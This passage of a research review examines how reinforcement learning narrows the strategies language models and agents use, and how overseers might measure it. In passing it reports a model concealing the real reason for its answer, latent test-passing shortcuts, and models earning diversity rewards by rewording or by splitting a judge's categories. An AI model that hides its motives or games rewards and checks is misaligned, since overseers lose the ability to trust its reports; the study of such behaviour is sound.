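Zhou and Li computed how likely the model was to write each of 1,530 valid, software-generated continuations at steps 25 and 275, to find where in a solution the probability had fallen. Before the first operation, the log probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token, which makes a typical token about 90 times less likely. After the first operation, it fell by 0.28 per token, or a factor of 1.3. The per-token comparison exaggerates the contrast because the part before the first operation is only a few tokens long. In total, the log probability fell by 8.5 before the first operation and 3.1 after it, so about a quarter of the loss occurred in the later part.

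Zhou and Li then tested directly whether the model could finish a strategy once it was started. They restated each puzzle, added only a first step such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. At training step 275, the model completed the chosen family in 1.8% of samples without the first step and in 21.2% with it. Random arithmetic after the first step would succeed about 7% of the time. At training step 50, the model completed the family in only 11.3% of samples when given the first step, so it later became better at finishing these families while starting fewer of them.

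The jump from 1.8% to 21.2% probably overstates the effect of supplying the first step. Without that step, the model reached a correct answer of any kind to the restated puzzle in only 6.0% of samples, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling, so something in the set-up had already lowered its success. The GRPO series avoids this problem because its accuracy without a supplied step was normal. In that series, supplying the first step raised completion of the chosen family from 10.4% to 18.8%.

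Finishing also gets harder when more work remains. On the 82 puzzles with four numbers, the late PPO model completed the chosen family only 4.9% of the time, even when given the first step. Random arithmetic would be expected to complete it 1.3% of the time.

Some missing families are easier to recover than others. Zhou and Li identified 28 that the model had started at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given the first step, the late model completed these 52.9% of the time, about as often as the model at step 50 (47.5%). It completed only 8.7% of the time when given the first step of families from a broader set of 276 that it never started. The late model could still finish families it had once used regularly, but many of the rarer ones were hard to recover even with the first step supplied.

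One problem from GSM8K shows the same pattern in ordinary mathematics. Henry bakes 15 more than twice as many cookies as last year, drops 5 and has 110 left. A 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct samples. After reinforcement learning, none of 64 samples did so, and 53 set up an equation.

When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that only the base model had used, it solved 85% of these cases on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown result, because the model could do the supplied calculation and then return to its usual method.

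### Attempts to bring the solutions back

Supplying a first step requires knowing one that works. Zhou and Li also tried changes that don't require this knowledge, using 64 samples for each of 100 puzzles.

| Change to the step-275 model | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
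| Layers 20 to 28 averaged with step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half the samples drawn from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Asking the model for a different method hardly helped. Averaging the weights of some later layers with their values at step 50 raised coverage by 37% without lowering pass@1. Taking half the samples from the old checkpoint recovered the most coverage but greatly lowered accuracy. Dang and colleagues had earlier proposed mixing weights from different checkpoints to counter lost diversity.

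Recovering missing solutions with old weights does not show that the late model still had them, because the old weights may have brought them back. It does give developers a practical reason to keep earlier checkpoints. The prefix test is better evidence about the late model, but an overseer who doesn't know the missing strategy can't supply its first step. For that overseer, a strategy the model could finish but never starts is about as useful as one it has lost.

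Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are more pessimistic about long RLVR runs. They probed models with prompts and concluded that distinct strategies become increasingly inaccessible, and they argue that this loss eventually makes accuracy collapse. Their findings may conflict less with Zhou and Li's than they seem to. Zhou and Li's late model also barely responded to a prompt for another method, so a prompt can fail to elicit a strategy that still works once something else starts it. Huang and colleagues also studied runs in which accuracy dropped abruptly, so the damage there may have gone further.

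### Why on-policy training narrows the search

RLVR is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns only from its own recently sampled attempts. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain how this can narrow a search even when the discarded strategies are just as good. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so a model that always uses one strategy scores as well as one that uses five. But a common strategy appears in more of the sampled attempts, so training reinforces it more.

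Zhou and Li give a simple formula for this effect in Countdown. If the model starts family b with probability q and then finishes it with probability m, the update changes the score that controls how often the model starts b in proportion to

q · (m − average m)

where the average is over all families, weighted by how often the model starts them. Take a model with three families:

| Family | Chance of starting | Chance of finishing | Push from the update |
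|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.072 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.012 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.084 |

The average chance of finishing is 0.38. A and B are equally reliable, but training reinforces A six times as much because the model already starts it six times as often. The update widens the gap in how often the model starts them, which makes the next update even more unequal.

Rare strategies are the most likely to lose probability because they often aren't sampled, so the update can't reinforce them. With 16 attempts per prompt, a strategy with a probability of 2% is absent from 72% of batches, and in those batches it loses probability whenever training raises the others. The early lead may also be due to chance. In a toy model with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues gave all three the same initial probability, and GRPO still concentrated on whichever one got ahead by chance.

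Reinforcement also spreads between similar traces. Huang and colleagues estimated how reinforcing one correct trace would change the probability of another. On MATH-500, it tended to raise the probability of traces that used the same method and had a weak or negative effect on traces that used different methods. A method can therefore become more likely overall even though the model almost never writes exactly the same trace twice.

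Common traces can gain more probability than rare ones without narrowing the search. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, in an idealised update with access to every correct trace, each correct trace gains probability in proportion to its probability in the base model. If two traces with probabilities of 10% and 1% both double, the first gains ten times as much, but the ratio between them stays the same. Real training uses only a few samples, so a rare trace missing from them gets none of the gain.

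In GRPO, a problem stops contributing to the update when every attempt at it succeeds, because no attempt beats the group average. But all problems share the same weights, and *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* notes that updates from other problems can still change the model's behaviour on one it has mastered.

For comparison, Zhou and Li used supervised fine-tuning on solutions generated by software. Coverage was 0.471 with one solution per training puzzle and 0.766 with eight, compared with 0.268 for the late GRPO checkpoint. However, the fine-tuned models were less accurate on a single attempt (0.120 and 0.293, against 0.429). When Zhou and Li then applied GRPO to a model fine-tuned on four solutions per puzzle, its token entropy fell to 0.085, a sign that narrowing had resumed.

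They also report that Olmo 3 kept most of the variety in its first calculations through DPO and reinforcement learning. That comparison starts after SFT, and other experiments on Olmo 3 found large losses during SFT. It therefore can't show that training as a whole preserved the base model's range.

### Forks in the training data

Dang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can also lower pass@k, so on-policy reinforcement can't be the only cause of narrowing. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) looks at the training data instead. It focuses on forks, points where several continuations look equally reasonable and the example solution takes one without explaining why.

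In the main test, a small model reads definitions such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3 and has to compute one variable, the target. The definitions form two chains with the same starting point, and only one chain leads to the target. An example solution that works forwards requires an immediate choice between the chains, which working backwards from the target avoids.

During training on forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. With backward solutions, pass@k quickly became nearly perfect at every k and stayed there. Adding one line to the forward solutions to explain the choice of chain also prevented the decline, so the direction of the working was not the cause. With that line, pass@32 reached at least 0.99 and stayed there in both models tested. When Nguyen and colleagues used GRPO after a short period of fine-tuning, coverage again shrank with forward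 solutions but not with backward ones.

Only one chain is right in this task, so the fall in pass@k reflects confident wrong guesses, not a loss of valid strategies. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for that loss. They trained models on school mathematics problems, with half the solutions in prose and half in Python code. When each training problem had a solution in only one form, the model's samples for each test problem increasingly came in a single form, and pass@k at large k dropped sharply. When each training problem had solutions in both forms, the model kept using both, and pass@k hardly fell.

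The overall mix was half and half in both versions, so variety across a dataset is not enough. A team that wants a model to keep several strategies for one problem may need to show it several for each problem. The Countdown results with eight solutions per puzzle also suggest this.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that training suppresses the lost coverage without erasing it, because pass@k partly recovered when they made the model start with a random choice among its eight most likely first tokens. Their comparison with higher temperatures makes this less convincing. For one model, after eight passes through the training data, raising the temperature to 1.3 worked about as well as varying the first token. Pass@8 was 0.72 with the higher temperature and 0.73 with varied first tokens, and pass@64 was 0.90 and 0.91, respectively.

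### Branch points later in a trace

Important choices can also come well after the first step. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens in GPT-3.5's outputs where the model suddenly went from low to high confidence in its final answer.

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study such choices in competition mathematics. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from leading models, divided them into steps and merged steps with the same meaning. This produced a tree for each problem that branches wherever solutions take different routes.

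They then gave partial solutions from 200 of these points to pairs of models. Both models in each pair had been trained to imitate a stronger model's traces, and one had then been trained further with RLVR. Each model wrote 128 continuations per partial solution, and a judge grouped them by meaning. RLVR lowered the average number of groups by 2.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8.0 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Supplying the first step of a missing strategy may therefore not be enough on longer problems, because the model can return to its usual route at a later branch.

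Saha and colleagues used mazes, where software can check every move, to separate RLVR's effect on the quality of moves from its effect on the range of routes tried. The Qwen model solved 7.6% of mazes after imitation alone and 13.0% after RLVR. When software blocked moves into walls, the imitation-only version solved 62.6% and the RLVR version 39.2%. The block helped the RLVR version less because it had already learned to avoid walls. The imitation-only version probably did better with the block because it explored more of the legal routes.

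The same training improved recovery from mistakes. At dead ends, the Qwen model's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. When researchers inserted an irrelevant step into mathematics problems' solutions, all four models with reinforcement learning recovered more often than their counterparts trained by imitation. A model whose samples all start the same way may therefore still reach an alternative after its first choice fails in a trace. Counting strategies only by how each trace begins would miss these later alternatives.

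### What a written trace leaves out

A strategy that appears in no trace may still have played a part in the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work in which researchers recovered the correct answer from a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally at each token, when the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. This shows that the text can leave out information relevant to the answer, so counting written strategies doesn't capture everything the model represents. It doesn't show that the model considered a second strategy or used the information.

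Asking the model what it considered is not a reliable solution. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought into the reasoning of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, after which it left Einstein out of a list. When they followed up, the model gave scholarly reasons, such as a focus on the twentieth century, and did not mention the inserted thought. In one sample, the model wrote in its trace before this explanation that the real motive had to stay hidden. An overseer who read that trace would have learned more than one who read only the explanation, but other traces may not reveal as much.

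*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tries to use a model's hidden state just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model will later call a tool. A team could train a similar predictor for strategies and check whether the hidden state still shows signs of a strategy that no longer appears in the samples. The predictor would need labelled examples of each strategy, so it could not find one that nobody had thought of.

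The same uncertainty applies to strategies that a team wants to eliminate, such as a shortcut that passes a test without solving the task. If the shortcut stops appearing in samples, training may have removed the ability, or the model may still be able to use the shortcut but no longer start it on its own. In Countdown, a first step of one number and one operation was enough to bring back families that had not appeared in 320 samples. A user's message or a tool's output could supply such a step by accident.

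## Plans and reasoning in agents

Most of the experiments so far compared finished solutions to a single problem. An agent usually plans before acting over many steps, so a monitoring team can compare its plans instead. Plans are short and an overseer can read them before the agent acts, but the agent may not follow them.

### Deciding when two plans differ

Classical planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal, offers a way to count distinct plans without a judge. In *From Stories to Cities to Games*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026) first choose the features that matter to the user. They define a plan's behaviour as its combination of values for those features, and the diversity of a set of plans as the number of distinct behaviours in it. For the first level of the video game *Super Mario Land*, they distinguish plans that kill an enemy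 from plans that avoid it, so two plans that kill it at different moments count as one behaviour.

In the earlier database example, an overseer might care whether a plan changes the stored data and whether the database has to go offline. These two yes-or-no features give four possible behaviours. Ten plans that leave the data alone and need no downtime count as one behaviour, even if they use different technical methods. The count is easy to reproduce, but it ignores any difference the chosen features don't cover.

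Counting plans also doesn't show whether the agent follows them. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) built an agent that develops research proposals through recorded operations, such as drawing an analogy between two pairs of concepts. They note that the record doesn't show that the final proposal depended on those operations. A team that measures diversity over plans should therefore check, on a sample of runs, whether different plans lead to different actions.

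### PlanSearch and the diversity of ideas

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) made an influential early case for varying plans in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. They noticed that repeated samples often changed minor details of a program but kept the same flawed idea. To test how much the idea matters, they had GPT-4o-mini write five plans for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each plan. Once the plan was fixed, the programs' success rates moved towards 0% or 100%. When a plan is bad, sampling more programs from it therefore adds little, and trying a new plan might work.

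Their method, PlanSearch, varies the plan in five steps:

1. The model lists observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. Software forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 11 subsets.
3. For each subset, the model derives further observations, and software again forms subsets.
4. For each of these, the model writes a plan in words. A further prompt asks it to suppose that the plan is wrong and write another.
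5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

The pseudocode makes the model less likely to ignore the observations and write its usual program. The whole procedure typically produces 300 to 400 programs per problem.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, PlanSearch raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass@200 from 55.6% with ordinary sampling to 77.0%. It raised the score of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, only from 90.8% to 91.3%. That model already explored at length before answering and had little room to improve, so the large gain seen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not carry over to current reasoning models.

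To measure idea diversity, the researchers took up to 40 programs per problem and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one in words. The same model then judged every pair as similar or not, and the score is

idea diversity = 1 − number of similar pairs / number of pairs

If 40 programs split evenly between two ideas, 380 of the 780 pairs are similar and the score is 0.51. With four equally common ideas, the score is 0.77. The score doesn't require consistent groups, so it avoids the clustering problem described earlier. But it measures the ideas in finished programs, not the plans the model wrote beforehand.

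Across models and search methods, higher idea diversity went with a larger relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200. Two features of the comparison may inflate this correlation. The diversity score includes wrong programs, so varied mistakes raise it. The relative gain also depends on pass@1, which PlanSearch often lowers. If pass@1 falls from 40% to 35% and pass@200 stays at 60%, the relative gain rises from 50% to 71% although the model solves no additional problems. PlanSearch's higher pass@200 scores show that it solved more problems, but not how much of the correlation this explains.

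### Research agents on MLE-bench

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studied plans in agents that build machine learning systems. The agents were tested on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which an agent wins a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human ones. The agents begin by drafting up to five ideas. The researchers recorded the type of model proposed in each draft, such as a decision tree or a transformer, and computed the entropy of these choices.

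In the first part of the study, agents with more varied plans won more medals across 11,000 runs with six language models. The models formed two clusters. The stronger three, which included OpenAI's o3, planned an average of 3.5 distinct architectures in their first five ideas, and the weaker three planned 2.8. Stronger models may simply be better at both planning and coding, so this correlation can't show that variety helps.

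The agent framework also affected diversity. When o3 ran in one framework, two architectures made up 70% of the initial drafts, while in another the four most common made up 68%. A team that changes frameworks between checkpoints could therefore mistake the framework's effect for a change in the model.

In the second part, an intervention, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the tasks in two frameworks, with the usual prompts and with prompts that asked for similar ideas. The latter prompts did reduce diversity, raising the share of tasks with at most two planned architectures from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one framework and 8.4 in the other.

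About half of this decline came from two tasks on converting written text to its spoken form. Agents with the low-diversity prompts repeatedly tried to use a model called T5 and ran out of time. Agents with the usual prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on. Variety thus protected the agents against plans they couldn't carry out, though this protection may matter less as agents become better at coding. It is less clear that variety helped them find better ideas.

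The low-diversity prompts also dropped the usual instruction to start with a simple idea and make later ones more complex, so the intervention changed more than diversity. The researchers acknowledge that changing the prompt may have had side effects. When they varied the temperature instead, the medal rate did not change.

### When narrowing helps an agent

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, three times each, for 324 runs. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so the agents differed only in how they chose what to try next. The benchmark embedded each agent's code after each of up to 100 steps and measured solution diversity as the number of clusters per valid step.

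This measure was not significantly associated with final performance, but early improvement was, and so was moving far from the starting code in a few consistent directions. The agent with the most clusters per step stayed closest to the starting code. An agent that kept a change only when it improved the score did almost as well as the best tree-search agent, with an average improvement of 0.192 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.193 for the tree-search agent.

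An earlier version, *FML-bench* (2025), found that among agents using the same language model, those with more varied exploration tended to do better. Either finding could depend on which agents were compared.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the best breadth of search depends on the task. An agent gains by following the first change that works when many small changes help, but it needs to keep several lines of search open when few do. They built a seventh agent that starts with the narrow approach and branches out when progress stalls, and it outperformed the other six. This single design provides initial support for the idea.

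The MLE-bench study measured plans at the start of a run, while Zou and colleagues measured code throughout it. An agent can start with varied plans and later focus on one productive direction. A monitoring team should compare checkpoints at the same stage of a run, because a fall in diversity within one run may only mean that the agent has found something that works.

### Many actions, few mechanisms

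An agent can also propose many actions that all depend on the same idea. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten text-based puzzles similar to escape rooms. In one, the agent must get rid of a beehive, and it can remove the hive in protective clothing, calm the bees with smoke, call an expert or lure the swarm to a tree. Each stage of a puzzle has four such routes, for a total of 56. An agent gets four attempts at each puzzle, and the software blocks any route the agent has already completed.

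When an approach failed, models often tried another tool that relied on the same mechanism. In its written thoughts about opening a rusty gate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered detergent, a metal pipe, a coin and a rolling basket. According to the researchers, these were all attempts to lubricate or lever open the same gate. They found that Qwen3-235B also considered a wide range of options without changing the mechanism. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick proposed few options.

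Suppose one agent lists ten actions for a stuck gate, seven that lubricate it and three that lever it open. Another lists only three actions: levering it open, climbing through a window and phoning the owner. The second list is shorter but includes three mechanisms rather than two. Word-based metrics may still rate the first list as more diverse, because its actions mention many different objects. If the gate is welded shut, all ten actions on the first list fail.

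The number of mechanisms, like the number of strategies, depends on how finely the counting rule divides them. Park and colleagues also base their account of repeated mechanisms on reading the agents' records, and they don't report how many mechanisms appear among the failed actions.

Their count of completed routes is more objective. The table compares the basic agent with two extensions. EscapeAgent keeps a list of unsolved tasks and proposes new combinations of tools. ReDNA, the researchers' own method, starts after repeated failures on one object. It prompts the model for two to four candidate actions without showing the goal or the failures, then shows the goal and the failures and has the model choose.

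| Model | Basic agent: routes (average steps) | EscapeAgent | ReDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 (26.9) | 37 (43.9) | 41 (32.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 (26.3) | 35 (44.9) | 38 (40.2) |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 (33.8) | 34 (48.3) | 36 (36.5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 (36.2) | 23 (52.7) | 29 (45.3) |

Four graduate students found an average of 44.75 routes under the same rules.

The researchers argue that EscapeAgent mainly adds actions within mechanisms that the model had already considered. The large increase in steps is consistent with this, but the routes were designed to use different mechanisms, so EscapeAgent must also have reached some new mechanisms. ReDNA found more routes in fewer steps with all four models, which is better evidence that the models searched differently.

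An agent's written ideas can also differ from its actions in these puzzles. In a puzzle about a laboratory blocked by zombies, Llama 4 Maverick noted that fire had once cleared the door and that its extinguisher was the opposite of fire, but it still used the extinguisher on the zombies. A count of the ideas in its thoughts would have included fire, although the agent never tried it.

### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

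The metrics in earlier sections mostly compare samples for one prompt at a time. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that these comparisons miss, which they call template collapse. They used reinforcement learning to train agents, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter model, on tasks such as web shopping and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. During training, the agents' reasoning drifted towards generic text that still varied between samples but depended less and less on the situation. For example, a Sokoban agent might write "I should plan my pushes carefully" in one sample and "Let me study the layout before I move" in another, and both sentences would fit any puzzle.

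A standard identity from information theory separates the two kinds of variety. Let X be everything the agent has in its context before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it then writes. Then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning across all prompts. H(Z|X) is the entropy of the reasoning for a single prompt, averaged over prompts, and is the part that token entropy estimates. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, or how much you can infer about a prompt from its trace.

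An example with four equally common prompts illustrates the four regimes the researchers distinguish. All values are in bits, and each prompt's traces are equally likely.

| Regime | What the model writes | Total, H(Z) | Mutual information | Within-prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four traces per prompt, none shared | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Template collapse | The same four traces for every prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
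| Compressed reasoning | One trace per prompt, none shared | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low-entropy collapse | One trace for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two regimes have the same within-prompt entropy, so measuring it can't distinguish them. Measuring the entropy of traces pooled across all prompts isn't enough either, because template collapse and compressed reasoning have the same total entropy.

### Which prompt did this trace come from?

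Mutual information is impractical to compute exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test:

1. Take a batch of P prompts and several traces for each.
2. Compute how likely the model would be to write each trace after every prompt in the batch.
3. Assign each trace to the prompt that makes it most likely.
4. Report the share of traces assigned to the prompt that really produced them.

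If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, the test's accuracy is at chance, which is 1/P for P prompts, or 1.56% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with eight.

A second version keeps the probabilities instead of only the best match. For a trace z from prompt x, it computes

[ln p(z|x) − ln((1/P) · Σⱼ p(z|xⱼ))] / length of z

and averages over traces. The first term is the trace's log probability after its own prompt, and the second uses its average probability over all prompts in the batch. If the trace is equally likely after every prompt, the difference is zero.

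Dividing by length biases the estimate. The difference in brackets cannot exceed ln P, or 2.08 for eight prompts, so the maximum per token is about 0.002 for a trace of 1,000 tokens and 0.004 for one of 500. If traces become shorter during training, as they did in all eight environments where the researchers checked, the estimate can rise even if the reasoning depends no more on the prompt than before. The researchers also use variants that rescale the difference by its typical variation in a batch, which may offset part of this effect.

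### Evidence that the measure tracks performance

The researchers compared training runs with different strengths of regularisation and different rules for filtering prompts. Across runs, the rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for a rescaled version of the mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for measures of entropy. Mutual information was the better guide to task success, but a correlation of +0.39 is moderate and leaves much of the difference between runs unexplained. It is also the highest value in a family of related measures, so it might be lower in a new set of runs.

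In training without a filter, matching accuracy also gave an early warning, falling well before task success did while within-prompt entropy stayed high. A team that watched only entropy and success would have seen nothing wrong until success fell. Using matching accuracy as an alarm would still require a threshold based on how much it normally varies between batches.

The proposed cause is a weak training signal. If all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the update contains little information about which reasoning worked. Regularisation, which keeps the model close to its earlier version and its entropy high, affects all prompts alike, so it dominates the update when rewards vary little. To test this, the researchers sorted Sokoban prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts and trained one model on each quarter of the prompts.

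| Variation in reward | Task success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Entropy was nearly the same in the highest and lowest quarters, although success differed by a factor of two. The experiment supports the claim that low reward variation reduces both performance and dependence on the prompt. It doesn't show that the reduced dependence causes the lower performance, because the intervention changed both.

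In other Sokoban runs, high matching accuracy did not mean a high success rate. When the researchers filtered prompts by trace length, matching accuracy was 91%, but the agent solved only 16% of puzzles. One version of their filter for reward variation had the highest success rate in the comparison, 45%, with a matching accuracy of only 36%.

A trace can be easy to match because it copies details from the prompt, even if the decision that follows ignores them. Deleting restated text before the test would help rule this out. An agent may also write generic text and still base its action on the situation, since a written trace may not contain everything that affects the choice.

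### What within-prompt metrics miss

Self-BLEU, embedding dispersion and the Vendi score can't detect template collapse when a team computes them for each prompt and averages the results, because a model that writes the same varied set of traces for every prompt still gets a good score on each one. A strategy count has the same weakness if the judge accepts generic approaches, such as "work backwards from the goal", as strategies.

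The matching test has the opposite weakness. A model can get a perfect score on it while using only one strategy per problem, as long as the details are specific to that problem. Detecting both failures requires a within-prompt strategy count and a test across prompts.

In mathematics, counting only correct samples helps exclude traces that ignore the numbers in the question, since these seldom reach the right answer. It is less effective for agents, because in a grid game with four possible moves, for instance, an agent can write a generic paragraph and still make a winning move.

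## What happens when a diversity metric becomes a training target

The last premise of the monitoring argument is that a metric stays informative while training continues. The experiments so far mostly used diversity metrics to observe models, but a developer who wants to prevent narrowing may add such a metric to the reward. One practical reason to try this is that varied plans can improve accuracy. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model different plans for the same problems and compared sets of 16 solutions. Majority voting was right on 58.1% of problems when all 16 solutions followed one plan, and on 64.9% when four solutions followed each of four plans. The difficulty is finding a reward that produces varied plans and not just varied phrasing.

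### Why rewording is the easier way to earn the reward

In ordinary samples, shared wording is some evidence of a shared strategy. Rewarding varied wording weakens that link, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and rewording a familiar solution is often safer than trying an unfamiliar one.

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with its usual strategy and 50% of the time with an unusual one. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.1 for unusual wording or 0.3 for an unusual strategy. Rewording the usual solution earns 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 points on average, while the unusual strategy earns 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. The bonus for the unusual strategy would have to exceed 0.76 for that strategy to score higher. Several methods give the bonus only to correct answers, which keeps the model from earning it with nonsense but doesn't remove the advantage of rewording.

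### What the rewards measure

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, introduced DIVER, which has two versions. (It is a different method from the similarly named DIVE.) One rewards low text overlap. For sample oᵢ in a group of G, the bonus is

TDᵢ = [1/(G − 1)] · Σ [1 − BLEU(oᵢ, oⱼ)], summed over all j ≠ i

The other rewards distinct equations, with a bonus equal to the share of a sample's equations that appear in no other sample. If six of a sample's eight equations also appear in other samples, the bonus is 0.25. Rewriting one of those six in different notation raises the bonus to 0.375.

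DIVER gives either bonus only for correct answers. The paper also proves that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. But the bonuses for individual tokens add up to the finished solution's diversity score, apart from a discount, so two correct solutions with different scores still receive different total rewards. The reward therefore affects which correct solutions the model becomes more likely to produce.

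A third kind of reward uses distances between embeddings. The simplest choice is the average distance between pairs of answers. Even if the embeddings are perfect, this average can be higher when a model repeats two extreme answers than when every answer is different. Suppose a model can recommend four cities, A to D, and the distance is 0.6 between A and B and 0.3 between every other pair. Two recommendations of A and two of B have an average distance of 0.40, while one of each city has only 0.35.

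*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes DQO, a method that uses the determinant of the similarity matrix instead. The determinant is zero for any set with exact copies and about 0.08 for the four different cities. In training, DQO adds one to each diagonal entry so the logarithm of the determinant stays finite. In an experiment on recommending cities, models trained with ordinary GRPO kept naming the same city, those rewarded for average distance named mostly two, and those trained with the determinant named the widest range. The determinant still depends on the embeddings, though, so a paraphrase that moves a solution's vector can raise it.

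The fourth kind rewards rare strategies. A judge or classifier groups the samples for a problem by strategy, and samples in small groups get a higher reward. This comes closest to what developers want, but it also rewards the model for differences that the judge mistakes for new strategies.

### DIVER and DQO under a strategy count

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* trained two base models with these methods for 100 steps on MATH problems. The table gives the expected number of strategies in 16 correct samples. The GPT-5.2 judge, which the researchers had checked against human labels, made all the counts except those in the fourth column.

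| Training | 3B, one run | 3B, mean of three runs (standard deviation) | 3B, one run, Claude judge | 7B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | | 2.129 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 (0.091) | 1.791 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 (0.141) | 1.766 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text overlap | 1.519 | 1.613 (0.088) | 1.756 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 (0.124) | 1.712 | 1.573 |

None of the rewards preserved the base model's range of strategies. They may also have made the loss worse, but this is less clear. The text-overlap version scored 0.27 below GRPO in the first 3B run, but the gap was only 0.09 over three runs, and 0.04 when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the first run. All three methods scored below GRPO on the 7B model, but that comparison uses only one run of each.

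Meanwhile, DIVER kept up the metrics it rewarded. To find out where the gain in textual diversity came from, the researchers split it into three parts. With q as the share of pairs that use different strategies, and bars for averages over two checkpoints, the change in average distance is

(1 − q̄)·Δd_same + q̄·Δd_diff + Δq·(d̄_diff − d̄_same)

Suppose q falls from 0.25 to 0.15, while d_same rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and d_diff from 0.60 to 0.66. The rise in d_same adds 0.080 to textual diversity, the rise in d_diff adds 0.012, and the fall in q subtracts 0.008. Textual diversity therefore rises by 0.084, although the samples have become more concentrated on one strategy.

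In the real run, 80.6% of the gain between steps 25 and 100 came from the first part, variation among solutions with the same strategy. If most pairs share a strategy, this part will be large even when all distances grow equally. But greater distances within or between existing strategies don't add a new one, and only the third part reflects a change in how the model divides its samples among strategies. Similarly, in the equation version, equations became much more varied in sets of four solutions with one strategy, but their variety barely changed in sets with two strategies.

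Over three runs, the text-overlap version of DIVER averaged 66.5% pass@32 on OlympiadBench, slightly above GRPO's 65.1%, but it showed no gain in strategies. A higher pass@k is therefore poor evidence that a diversity reward has widened the range of strategies.

Longer training didn't help. After 200 steps, GRPO and the text-overlap version both had a count of 1.45. DQO kept 1.59, but its pass@1 was only 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

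### A judge as the reward

The same researchers then rewarded the strategy count more directly. During training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as the judge and grouped each problem's correct samples by strategy. Each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, a smoothed version of 1/√n, or 1/n. Under 1/√n, eight correct solutions in one group receive a total bonus of 2.83, while two groups of four receive 4. The total rises by the same amount whether the model finds a second strategy or gets the judge to split one strategy into two.

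| Training of the 3B model | Strategies, training judge (Qwen) | Strategies, independent judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

With the 1/√n bonus, the strategy count fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the independent judge. All three versions ended below GRPO on the independent judge's count. Before training, the independent judge counted more strategies than the training judge, but within the first few steps it counted fewer.

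A team that relied on the training judge could have missed the problem, because only the independent judge showed a large loss. The training judge counted more strategies for the smoothed version than for GRPO, and the smoothed version's pass@1 was also higher (29.4% against 27.8%).

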